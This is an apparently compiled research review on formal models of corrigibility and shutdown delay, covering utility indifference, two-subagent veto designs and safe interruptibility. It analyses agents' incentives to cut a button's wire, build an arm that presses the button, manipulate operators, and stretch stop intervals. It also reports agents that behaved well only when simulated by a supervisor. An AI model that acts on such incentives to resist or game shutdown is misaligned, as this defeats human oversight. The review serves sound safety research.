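# Shutdown delay and incentives to cause or prevent a button press in formal models of corrigibility

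## The shutdown problem and the time between a stop command and a halt

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that people can switch off and that is still useful the rest of the time. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, splits it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem belongs to the study of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its operators, and switching it off is a blunt form of correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion and took shutdown as their test case because a single button raises most of the difficulties.

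Most formal models treat a stop as one event. In Thornley's model, a button press takes the agent to a state in which it "shuts down immediately". Real stops take time. Perez (2026) criticises the habit of treating them as a single act in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems. A train needs time to brake, and no rule can shorten that time. An AI agent halfway through a task may have a command running or a file half written.

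A press is an authorised person giving the stop command, by a button or any other signal. A halt is the moment after which the agent takes no further action. The time between them is the stop interval, and its length in time steps is the shutdown latency, L. An agent that still acts during those steps might learn that it is stopping, collect reward, or lengthen the interval, none of which a one-step model can represent.

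### The decision theory behind the models

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Because an agent is rarely certain what its action will lead to, an expected-utility maximiser weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. If action a leads to outcome o with probability p(o; a), the agent picks the a that maximises Σ p(o; a) · U(a, o).

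A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it can meet. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. It receives utility as a number, called the reward, at each time step, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts as about 0.73 now.

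A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. It can represent shutdown as an off state, in which the agent does nothing and which it cannot leave.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, which leaves it with a reward of 0. If we ignore the walk to the door, carrying is worth 1 without these interventions and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 with them. A robot that maximises reward therefore learns to sort indoors, where it won't be shut down, even though nobody wanted to change its job.

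### Five desiderata, and the default reason to resist

Soares and colleagues suppose that the programmers have two utility functions in hand. The task utility, U_N, describes the agent's ordinary goal and may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, is meant to make the agent shut down after a press. The aim is to combine the two into one function U that meets five desiderata:

1. After a press, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
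2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U favours building subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

Desiderata 2 and 3 rule out incentives for button manipulation, which is any action by the agent that changes the probability or timing of a press. Thornley's three requirements leave out the desideratum about subagents, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also drops the ban on causing a stop, since an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

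None of the five requirements mentions time. An agent that starts shutting down at once and finishes a week later arguably meets the first requirement. Soares and colleagues knew that "shut down" was hard to define, and their example involves delay. An agent is putting up a building when the signal arrives. If it immediately lets go of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days.

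An agent has an incentive to resist shutdown because it can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to operate. With U_N alone, desideratum 2 therefore fails for almost any choice of U_N. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper stresses that this incentive follows from maximising expected utility and requires no built-in survival instinct.

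An illustrative calculation for the warehouse robot shows how large the incentive can be, though only the sorting reward of 0.6 comes from Orseau and Armstrong. At γ = 0.9, sorting boxes forever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose an operator will press the button at the start of the next step with probability p, and never after that, and that a press turns the robot off for good with no further reward. If the robot spends the current step cutting the wire to the button instead of sorting, it gives up 0.6 and avoids an expected loss of p × 0.9 × 6 = 5.4p. Cutting the wire therefore has the higher expected reward when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%.

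The "almost any goal" argument is still the standard starting point; *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, opens its literature review with it. Thorstad thinks the argument proves less than people assume, because an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. That seems right, and it means the argument establishes only a default. If a robot's reward depends only on boxes, that reward alone gives it an incentive to avoid shutdown, but whether an agent that also cares about obeying its operators has this incentive depends on how much weight it gives obedience relative to its other goals.

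### From press to halt

A stop can involve five events: somebody presses the button, the agent learns of the press, the agent or an external mechanism responds, the agent halts, and finally the effects it started in the outside world end.

These events need not happen in that order, and some may not happen at all. For example, a power cut can halt an agent that never learns of the press. If the agent gets advance notice, meaning information before a press or halt that one is coming, the learning comes first.

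Software can report that it has stopped a command while the command is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) studied the program that surrounds a language model and turns its replies into actions. In one test of Joshi's own program, a keyboard interrupt arrived while a 30-second command was running. The program immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end, and the program exited only after about 30 seconds. This happened in all three runs. Timing the stop by the report would have given a latency near zero. The test covered only one program and was run by its builder, so it shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

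External effects can occur even later. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) counts an effect as carried out once the tool can no longer undo it, and finds that in widely used agent frameworks this can happen after the caller has been notified of the cancellation.

The best latency is sometimes greater than zero. Perez cites an international machinery standard, IEC 60204-1, which distinguishes a stop that removes power immediately from a controlled stop that removes power only once the machine has stopped. In a chemical plant, an immediate stop can cause the release that the operators were trying to avoid. Agents spread over several computers and services are also harder to stop, since halting one part may leave the activity running in another.

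### Buttons that cause a halt and buttons that request one

A shutdown button can either halt the agent directly or only tell it that someone wants it to stop, leaving the agent to stop itself. Thornley's button is of the first kind. It transmits a signal that shuts the agent down, so the agent can influence the shutdown only through what it does before the press. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested the second kind. A language model was partway through a routine server task when a halt notice appeared in the output of one of its commands, and the researchers counted how many more commands it issued. That count is a shutdown latency, with each command as one time step.

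It is not always clear whether the button in a model requests a shutdown or forces one. Soares and colleagues describe a button that "causes the agent to stop operating". In their mathematics, though, the press is only a request, because the agent observes it and then chooses its last action, with shutting down as one of the options. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) covers both kinds by using separate variables for the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, and the shutdown itself. When someone pulls the plug, the request determines the shutdown directly and the agent's decision has no effect.

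One product can have both kinds of button. Perez observes that a language model's output does nothing until the surrounding program executes it, so an operator can either ask the model to stop or stop the program, for instance by revoking its passwords and keys. A causing button, which stops the program directly, can still be slow. Joshi's keyboard interrupt went to the program, not the model, and the halt took half a minute.

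### Four questions for every model

The effect of a delay on an agent's incentives depends on details that one-step models leave out. Four questions bring them out:

1. Who or what brings about the halt?
2. What reward does the agent collect during the stop interval?
3. What can it learn there?
4. Can it change the interval's length?

Causing and requesting buttons differ in who brings about the halt. If the warehouse robot from the earlier example keeps sorting and earning reward for L steps after a press, the press reduces its return by 6 × 0.9^L instead of 6. Cutting the wire then raises its expected return only if p, the probability of a press, exceeds 1 / (9 × 0.9^L). With L = 10, this threshold rises from 11% to about 32%. From L = 21 onwards, cutting the wire is never worthwhile, even if the press is certain. If the robot earns nothing while it winds down, the threshold stays at 11%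 regardless of L. Rewarding the robot during the delay therefore weakens its incentive to prevent a press, but also gives it an incentive to stop slowly, since each extra step before the halt earns another 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a button press as evidence that the robot has misjudged what the human wants, and Thorstad similarly argues that a shutdown request is a credible sign that carrying on would end badly. An agent can use that evidence, for better or worse, only if it has steps left after the press. Orseau and Armstrong left open a related problem about advance notice. If people interrupt a robot every night at 2 a.m., or announce an interruption beforehand, the robot should prepare its current tasks for it. They thought this might need "a completely different solution".

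Definitions most easily miss the agent's control over the interval's length. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges that its definition of not resisting shutdown allows an agent to resist for a time if it shuts down later, so any finite L satisfies the definition. Carey and Everitt set a stricter standard by requiring that shutdown follow a request with certainty, but their variable records only whether the agent has shut down, not how long it took. They treat a longer interaction as a series of one-step problems.

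The first three models below each represent a button press very simply. In utility indifference, a press is an observation that switches the agent from U_N to U_S plus a compensating amount. In safe interruptibility, a press temporarily replaces the agent's policy with one imposed from outside. In the off-switch game, a press ends the game with a utility of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and offer their game as a stand-in for richer situations, including ones with complex interactions over time.

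### What theorems, simulations and tests can show

The following sections cover theorems, then simulations, then measurements and tests on running AI agents. Where nobody has published a result for a stop that takes several steps, this report derives one from the published model and labels it as its own derivation.

A theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a given system meets them. Thorstad criticizes a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on these grounds. They prove that shutdown avoidance is likely in unfamiliar situations, but only if training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit the training data. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible for present systems.

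Simulations show that a learning algorithm arrives at some behaviour in a world the researchers designed, as measured by a score they chose. The score can mislead, as in a small grid world Thorstad describes, where an agent gets the maximum score for "usefulness" but tends to collect fewer coins than an ordinary learner. This happens because the score compares the agent's run only with other runs of the same length.

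Tests on running agents concern the systems people use, but the results can depend on the wording of an instruction. Thorstad cites a follow-up to a well-known experiment in which three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply. Perez adds that the scenarios are stylised and that models often suspect they are being tested, so such experiments show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. *ShutdownMod* places shutdown requests at different points in existing benchmark tasks to try to approximate ordinary use more closely. Measured delays need a further check because a late halt is not by itself evidence of resistance. In Joshi's test, the surrounding program imposed the 30-second delay, and the language model could not affect it.

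## Utility indifference when stopping takes several steps

Utility indifference is a way of adjusting an agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same total utility whether or not the button is pressed. Armstrong introduced it in *Utility indifference* (2010) with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An AI that foresees this will first try to take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI value an explosion as much as no explosion, and leave the rest of its goals unchanged. The designers can do this without understanding those goals, which is much of the appeal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents another method meant to work for any goal.

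Soares and colleagues turned the idea into a small model of a shutdown button and proved six theorems about it. The first two show why a simpler scheme fails, the next three show what indifference achieves, and the sixth shows a drawback of it.

### An action, an observation and a final action

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent's observation, o, shows which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole run. The probability of each observation, p(o; a₁), can depend on the first action, so the agent can influence whether the button is pressed, for example by deceiving the programmers or blocking the button.

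The agent plans backwards. For each combination of a₁ and o, it finds the final action that would give the highest U. It then picks the first action with the highest expected U, assuming it will take those final actions.

The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use the task utility U_N if no press comes and the shutdown utility U_S if one does. Suppose U_S equals c_high if the final action is a shutdown and a smaller number, c_low, otherwise. With any two such numbers, the agent will shut down after a press. But the size of c_high also determines whether, before any press, the agent would like one to happen.

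### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

Let v(a) be the task utility that the agent gets after first action a if no press comes. Compare a default action, a*, with a manipulative action, a⁻, that costs χ units of task utility and lowers the probability of a press by δ. If q is the probability of no press under the default action, the two expected utilities are:

E[U; a*] = q · v(a*) + (1 − q) · c_high

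E[U; a⁻] = (q + δ) · v(a⁻) + (1 − q − δ) · c_high

Since v(a⁻) = v(a*) − χ, subtracting the first line from the second gives δ · (v(a⁻) − c_high) − q · χ. The manipulation gives the agent an extra chance δ of receiving v(a⁻) instead of c_high, but the agent loses χ when nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The agent gains from the manipulation whenever c_high is below v(a⁻) − qχ/δ. So if the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent a press (Theorem 1).

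Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. An action a⁺ that carries a utility penalty of χ and raises the probability of a press by δ is worth taking whenever c_high is above v(a⁺) + qχ/δ.

For example, let v(a*) = 10, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, and let manipulation reduce utility by χ = 1. The agent then prevents a press if c_high is below 7.75 and causes one if it is above 10.25. Between these values it does neither. If χ is 0.1, this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If χ is 0, the only value that gives the agent no incentive to manipulate is 10, the task utility available without a press. Soares and colleagues propose that value for this simple case.

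They consider too high a payoff potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. Thorstad, who drops the ban on causing a stop, would need some other requirement to rule this out.

Even a well-chosen c_high soon becomes wrong, because the agent's prospects under U_N change. If they improve, for example because the agent wins the lottery, it has a new reason to prevent a press, and if they worsen, it has a reason to cause one. The payment therefore has to change with those prospects.

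### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues replace the fixed payoff with a compensation term, f, which they add to U_S after a press:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part is a bonus equal to the task utility the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent gains nothing by preventing one. The second part is a penalty equal to the shutdown utility the agent expects after a press, so the agent gains nothing by causing one.

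After a press, the agent acts purely to maximise U_S (Theorem 3). By the time it chooses its final action, f is a constant, and adding the same constant to every option does not change which option is best.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. After a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press] plus f. Since f subtracts E[U_S | press] and adds E[U_N | no press], the total is E[U_N | no press], the same as without a press. The probability of a press therefore drops out of the calculation, and the agent won't give up any task utility merely to change that probability.

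According to Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that the button would not be pressed, and it continues to act like one if the button isn't pressed. The agent doesn't hold that false belief. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers this an advantage, because planting false beliefs in a very capable AI could have unpredictable effects.

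The formula for f works only if a press and no press are both possible. If the agent learns that a press is certain, its expected task utility given no press becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong warned of this in his 2010 paper and recommended tying the explosion to a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent can't predict. In the 2015 version, the signal must pass through a random gate that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Without such a gate, a perfectly reliable advance warning would make the agent certain of a press, and the formula would be undefined.

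### What the agent will not pay for

The penalty part of f has a serious side effect. Suppose the agent can start with action A or action B. A is better by ε under U_N if the button is not pressed, and B is better by δ under U_S if it is. By Theorem 6, the agent chooses A, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a construction project. The agent is writing the software for some heavy machinery, and with a little extra effort it could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. Even if U_S severely penalizes the agent when the machines keep running after a press, leaving out the safe halt lowers E[U_S | press] and raises f by the same amount. The agent therefore gains nothing from the extra effort, so it leaves the safe halt out.

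Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the shutdown equipment and may dismantle it if it needs raw materials. He proposes combining indifference with other, more active safeguards. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between two of their desiderata, because an agent that must behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the button is pressed can't also give up task utility to keep itself stoppable.

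### The coin and the arm

Theorem 4 rules out giving up utility just to change the probability of a press, but it doesn't rule out changing *when* a press happens. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how an agent could exploit this.

Let U_N be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or first build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, the agent compares the two options by their expected task utility given no press. If it only watches, heads and tails are equally likely given no press, so the expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expectation is 10.

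The agent therefore builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but when it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives compensation of 10, as though it had won. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, because that arm would cause a press when the agent would otherwise have won. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a related manipulation in which the agent causes presses in some situations and prevents equally many in others, leaving the overall probability of a press unchanged. This still defeats the purpose of the button, which is to let people choose in which situations to press it.

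### Replacing the condition with an intervention

The arm looks valuable because the agent *conditions* on there being no press. An unpressed button would be evidence of heads, and the agent treats producing this evidence as if it caused heads. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics say recommends that people "manage the news". They suggest counterfactual reasoning as a possible fix but leave the details to future work.

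A counterfactual calculation works out what would happen if something outside the model set the button to "unpressed", regardless of what would normally determine its state. This is usually written do(unpressed). In the coin example, setting the button this way gives the agent no information about the coin, so both options are worth 5. The agent therefore has no reason to build the arm, and it has a reason not to if building the arm would lower its utility at all.

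This fix has its own problems. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* implements the counterfactual with a hidden three-sided die. One very unlikely result jams the button so that it can't go down, another equally unlikely result pushes it down automatically, and the third, which almost always comes up, does nothing. The agent's utility counts only the two unlikely results, scoring the ordinary goal in the first and the shutdown goal in the second. Nothing anyone does to the button matters in either case, so the agent has no incentive to touch it.

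However, the agent now plans as if a press had nothing to do with people's wish to press the button. Another agent with ordinary beliefs could win bets against it on that assumption. Worse, the agent's ordinary goal counts only in worlds where the button is jammed. In some of those worlds, people try the button, find that it doesn't work, and turn to other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent this in advance, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. This is a particular problem for slow stops, because the natural safeguard against a stop that drags on is a second, harsher one, such as cutting the power. If people would also use that safeguard when the button fails, the agent has a reason to disable it.

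### Two subagents with a veto each

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell use counterfactuals differently. Their AI contains two subagents that must agree on every action, and if either vetoes, the AI takes a default action. One subagent maximises E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(pressed)], each given what the AI has observed so far.

They argue informally for three claims:

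1. Each subagent acts as though the button will certainly end up in its favour, so each is happy to stake all its influence on the outcome. After a press the shutdown subagent has full control, and without one the task subagent does.
2. Before the button's state is known, any action the AI takes must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The shutdown subagent would therefore veto the creation of a successor that can't be shut down.
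3. Neither subagent thinks anything can influence the button, so neither tries to manipulate it.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about the third claim, because bets with outside agents might restore the incentive. The second claim is the main advance over the compensation term because it gives the AI a reason to stay stoppable before anyone presses the button.

Choosing the default action is difficult. If the default is to do nothing, which seems safe, the shutdown subagent will veto everything unless some other action has higher utility under U_S. The designers also have to decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets and prevent either from acting alone.

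A commenter on the proposal also raised the case of an investment that loses 1 unit now and gains 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent acts as though the press will come before any return arrives, so it would apparently veto the investment. The reply was that these numbers are in units of U_N and that the investment might score quite differently under U_S. That is fair, but it means the designers need a U_S that doesn't penalize the spending. Another commenter notes that since both subagents expect the button to move by itself, neither has a reason to let people near it. They might accept having it in a vault with no humans inside. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their design does nothing to maintain the button or protect its operators.

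The proposal's extension to many time steps has one subagent for each time at which the button could first be pressed, and one for the case where it is never pressed. With ten possible times, there are eleven subagents, each with a veto. The extension allows a press at any step but does not cover how long the AI takes to stop afterwards.

### Replacing the final action with a stop interval

Soares and colleagues also give the agent just one action after the press. The extension below replaces that action with L actions followed by a halt. Its results are derived here from the published model and do not appear in the papers.

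In this extended model, let f depend only on what happened up to the press. It is then a constant throughout the stop interval, so Theorem 3 carries over: only U_S determines what the agent does between the press and the halt. (In a footnote, Soares and colleagues warn that with many actions and observations, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. That makes it harder to compute, but it is still a constant once the press has come.)

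The definition of U_S now matters much more than in the original model. If it assigns c_high to halting at any time, then halting after one step scores the same as halting after a thousand. The agent gains nothing by running longer, since its task no longer counts, but it also has no reason to hurry.

Suppose instead that U_S subtracts k for each step of running, so that a halt after L steps is worth c_high − kL. The agent now has an incentive to halt as soon as it can, perhaps too soon. If a crane needs three steps to lower its load safely and dropping the load reduces U_S by 5, the agent lowers the load when k = 1, because the three steps reduce U_S by only 3. When k = 2, they reduce it by 6, so the agent drops the load. The per-step penalty must also apply to an agent that never halts. If refusing to stop gives a fixed c_low = 0 while c_high = 10 and k = 1, any stop that needs more than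 ten steps is worth less than refusing.

Discounting has a similar effect, but its direction depends on the sign of c_high. If c_high is 10 and the agent receives it at the halt, then at γ = 0.9 a halt three steps later is worth 7.29, so the agent hurries. If c_high is −10 and c_low is −20, halting is still the better outcome, but postponing the payoff by three steps improves it to −7.29, so the agent delays. Adding the same constant to both payoffs doesn't change what the agent does after a press in the one-step model, but it can make the agent delay instead of hurry once the agent can choose when to halt.

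### Before the press, the agent ignores the length of the interval

A penalty for each step affects only the choices the agent has after the press. Much of the latency may depend on earlier choices, and Theorem 6 applies to those.

Suppose the agent can install one of two conveyor systems. The first gives 10.01 in task utility and takes 100 steps to wind down, while the second gives 10 and takes one step. U_S subtracts 1 per step, so its value after a press is −100 for the first system and −1 for the second. The compensation is 10.01 + 100 = 110.01 for the first and 10 + 1 = 11 for the second. The agent therefore expects a total of 10.01 from the slow system and 10 from the fast one, whether or not the button is pressed. It installs the slow system, and would do so even if U_S subtracted a million per step. If someone then presses the button, the agent will wind the system down as fast as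 it can, which takes 100 steps.

Advance notice doesn't help. Armstrong proves a lemma about an agent that can gain a by acting now or b by waiting, and that knows its utility function will change before the wait is over. If b is larger, the agent waits, and so never acts. A robot that knew a press was coming in two steps would therefore start a job worth 6 that it couldn't finish in time, rather than complete one worth 5. Armstrong presents this as a merit because it shows that the agent doesn't scheme about the change. This behavior is the opposite of the preparation that Orseau and Armstrong wanted before a predictable interruption.

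The two-subagent design does better here. If U_S penalizes each step before shutdown and the default action leaves the AI able to stop in one step, the shutdown subagent will veto the slow conveyor unless it gets something at least as valuable in return. This protection depends on the default action, though. If the AI already takes 100 steps to stop under that action, neither subagent has to agree to anything faster.

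*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the utilities instead of adding them, with the task utility last. The agent maximises task utility only among policies that satisfy the higher-ranked requirements, one of which is to leave the predicted probability of a successful shutdown unchanged. Such an agent would not give up its shutdown behaviour for a tiny gain in task utility, but it might still stop more slowly for one. The slow conveyor always stops eventually, so it leaves that probability at 1 unless the designers define success with a deadline.

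### When the compensation is computed

In the one-step model, the agent's reward is calculated as if the press and the halt happen at the same time. When stopping takes several steps, the designers have to decide whether the agent keeps earning task reward between the press and the halt, and whether to compute f at the press or at the halt.

For example, suppose that the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, that 10 steps remain when the press comes, and that L = 3. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that U_S is always 0. Without a press, the agent would earn 10. The compensation equals the task reward for the steps that remain when it is calculated, so it is 10 if calculated at the press and 7 if calculated at the halt.

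| Task reward during the interval | f computed at | Reward earned | f | Total | Total for any L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Press | 3 | 10 | 13 | 10 + L |
| Continues | Halt | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Stops | Press | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stops | Halt | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 − L |

If reward continues after the press and f is computed at the press, the agent's total counts the same three steps twice, once as reward and once as compensation. The agent would give up as much as 3 units to cause a press that would not otherwise happen. After the press, it gains 1 for each step it adds to the interval, and its total reaches 20 if it can keep going for all ten steps. Designers could easily make this mistake, for example by leaving the reward on so that a robot finishes its work carefully.

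The obvious repair is to subtract the reward the agent will earn during the interval. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define the correction broadly enough to do this, as the old reward the agent loses minus the later reward it expects under its own policy. In the example, f falls to 10 − 3 = 7 and the total to 10, so the agent no longer gains from a press. After the press, however, f is fixed and each extra step still earns 1, so an agent that can stretch the interval to ten steps will do so. A correct prediction of this sets f to 0 and the total is still 10, so the agent is indifferent to the button but keeps working until its time runs out.

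If reward continues after the press and f is computed at the halt, each extra step earns 1 and reduces the compensation by 1, so neither the press nor the length of the interval affects the total. But f now depends on what the agent does after the press, and Theorem 3 no longer holds. If the agent spends the interval arranging a deal that would have doubled its reward from the halt onwards, f rises from 7 to 14. The agent therefore has a reason to keep pursuing its old task when it should be winding down.

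If reward stops at the press and f is computed then, the agent is indifferent to the press and to L, so any incentive to halt quickly has to come from U_S. This setup matches the original definition, in which U_N doesn't count after a press and f depends only on what came before. It also fits later versions. Armstrong applies the correction when the agent receives the signal, Armstrong and O'Rourke apply it once, just after the change, and Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) applies it only at the press.

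**If reward stops and f is computed at the halt**, the agent loses 1 unit of utility for each step of the interval. It would give up as much as 3 units to prevent a press that was otherwise certain, and as much as 1.5 to prevent one with a probability of one half. After a press, it has an incentive to halt quickly. (As before, it might also be able to raise f by improving its prospects during the interval, but the figure of 7 assumes that it can't.) Of the four schemes, only this one gives the agent a reason to shorten the interval before a press. With a press probability of one half, faster brakes that cut L from 3 to 1 are worth 1 unit. But if the agent loses 0.5 units by installing the brakes and 0.2 by cutting the wire to the button, the net gains are 0.5 and 1.3, so it cuts the wire.

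The timing of the compensating reward also matters if the agent discounts later rewards. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of reward are worth about 6.51 at the press. If the designers compute this amount at the press but give it to the agent three steps later, at the halt, without adjusting for the discount, it is worth only about 4.75 at the press. This 27% loss again gives the agent a reason to prevent the press. Other timing errors occur in one-step models. Holtman found that computing f from one step before the press can give the agent a spurious bonus for an earlier press, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a compensating reward based on the agent's prospects at the button can leave the agent with an incentive to avoid reaching the button.

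### Indifference to the press and concern for speed

No payment can make the agent indifferent to a press at every latency L and also give it a reason to prepare for a quick stop. If the agent is indifferent at every L, its total after a press always equals its total without one. The total without a press doesn't depend on L, because no stop takes place, so the total after a press can't depend on L either. Before the press, the agent therefore has no reason to care how long the stop would take.

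The agent may still hurry to stop after the press. Suppose the reward stops and the designers compute f at the press, as in the scheme above, but U_S also includes a penalty of 1 per step. The agent expects to lose 3 to the penalty, and f compensates for that loss, so its total stays at 10 and it is indifferent to the press. Once f is fixed, each step the agent saves raises its total by 1, so it halts as soon as it can.

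To give the agent a reason to prepare before the press, the designers must give up some indifference. They could set f as if the stop would take three steps, whatever the agent had done to change its length. The total after a press would then be 10 − (L − 3), or 13 − L. At L = 3 the agent is neutral about the press, and it has a reason to build a faster stop. If it reduces L to 1, its total after a press is 12, and it has an incentive to cause one. If L grows to 5, the total is 8, and it has an incentive to prevent one.

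## Safe interruptibility when an interruption is delayed or announced

Utility indifference compensates the agent for a button press, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility leaves the rewards unchanged and controls what the agent learns from an interruption. Safe interruptibility also differs in assuming that the agent resumes work after a stop and that operators may interrupt it many more times.

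The warehouse robot from the first section learned to sort boxes indoors because operators kept shutting it down in the rain. Its learning algorithm treated those shutdowns as part of the outdoor environment, like the rain. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so that it keeps carrying boxes.

### Interruption as a policy imposed on the agent

Their main idea is to model an interruption as a change to the agent's policy instead of as part of the environment. During an interruption, another policy temporarily picks the agent's actions, and the learning algorithm treats those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself.

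An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. For a simple button, I is 1 while someone is pressing it and 0 otherwise.
- The sequence θ puts an upper limit, θ_t, on the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t.
- The interruption policy determines what the agent does during the interruption, such as stopping all motion or stepping back from a cliff.

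At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t · I, and its own base policy otherwise.

Suppose an agent has been learning under interruptions up to time t, and the interruptions then stop for good. The gap at t is the difference between the expected reward of the best possible policy from then on and that of the agent's base policy. The base policy is asymptotically safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ rising towards 1 for which this gap shrinks to zero as t grows. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

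### Why maximising the reward actually received fails

Theorem 8 shows that an agent can fail this test because it is too good at collecting reward. Let γ = 0.5, with the agent starting in state s₁. Action b keeps it there and gives a reward of 0.9. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, where a gives a reward of 1 again. But interruptions happen in s₂, and an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives a reward of 0 there.

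Without interruptions, always taking a is best and is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the same policy earns 1 at the first step and at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in expectation at the second. Even a reward of 1 at every later step would add only 0.5, so the total is below 1.75. This is less than the value of staying in s₁, which is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

An agent that maximises its reward with the interruptions included therefore stays in s₁. Like the warehouse robot, it avoids interruption, in this case by never entering s₂, and its policy remains 0.2 short of the best one forever.

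### Q-learning, Sarsa and a modified Sarsa

Whether a real learning algorithm makes this mistake depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for the long-run reward of taking action a in state s. After each step, which pays r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q-value of any action in s′)

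Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Suppose both tables already hold the values that are correct for Theorem 8's example without interruptions: 2 for a and 1.9 for b in s₁, and 2 for a and 1 for b in s₂. The agent takes a in s₁ and reaches s₂, where an interruption forces it to take b.

Q-learning's target for the first move is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. The forced action doesn't affect it because a is still the best action in s₂. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is less than the 1.9 for staying in s₁. As θ approaches 1, nearly every visit to s₂ produces a low target, and Sarsa learns to stay in s₁.

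Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing that term. Their Safe-Sarsa draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forced a different action. The target then tends to 2 again, and the algorithm is safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the equation it solves. Q-learning ignores them, and it is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another. But being off-policy is not the deciding factor, because a version of Sarsa much like Safe-Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores interruptions. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, take interruptions fully into account. Orseau and Armstrong had been unsure whether methods that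 search directly for policies could be made safely interruptible, and this result gives some reason for doubt.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted its real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Agents trained with Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept aborting their task. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, in all 100 training runs. The Q-learning agents received less reward, but the simulation revealed their attempts to exploit the flaw.

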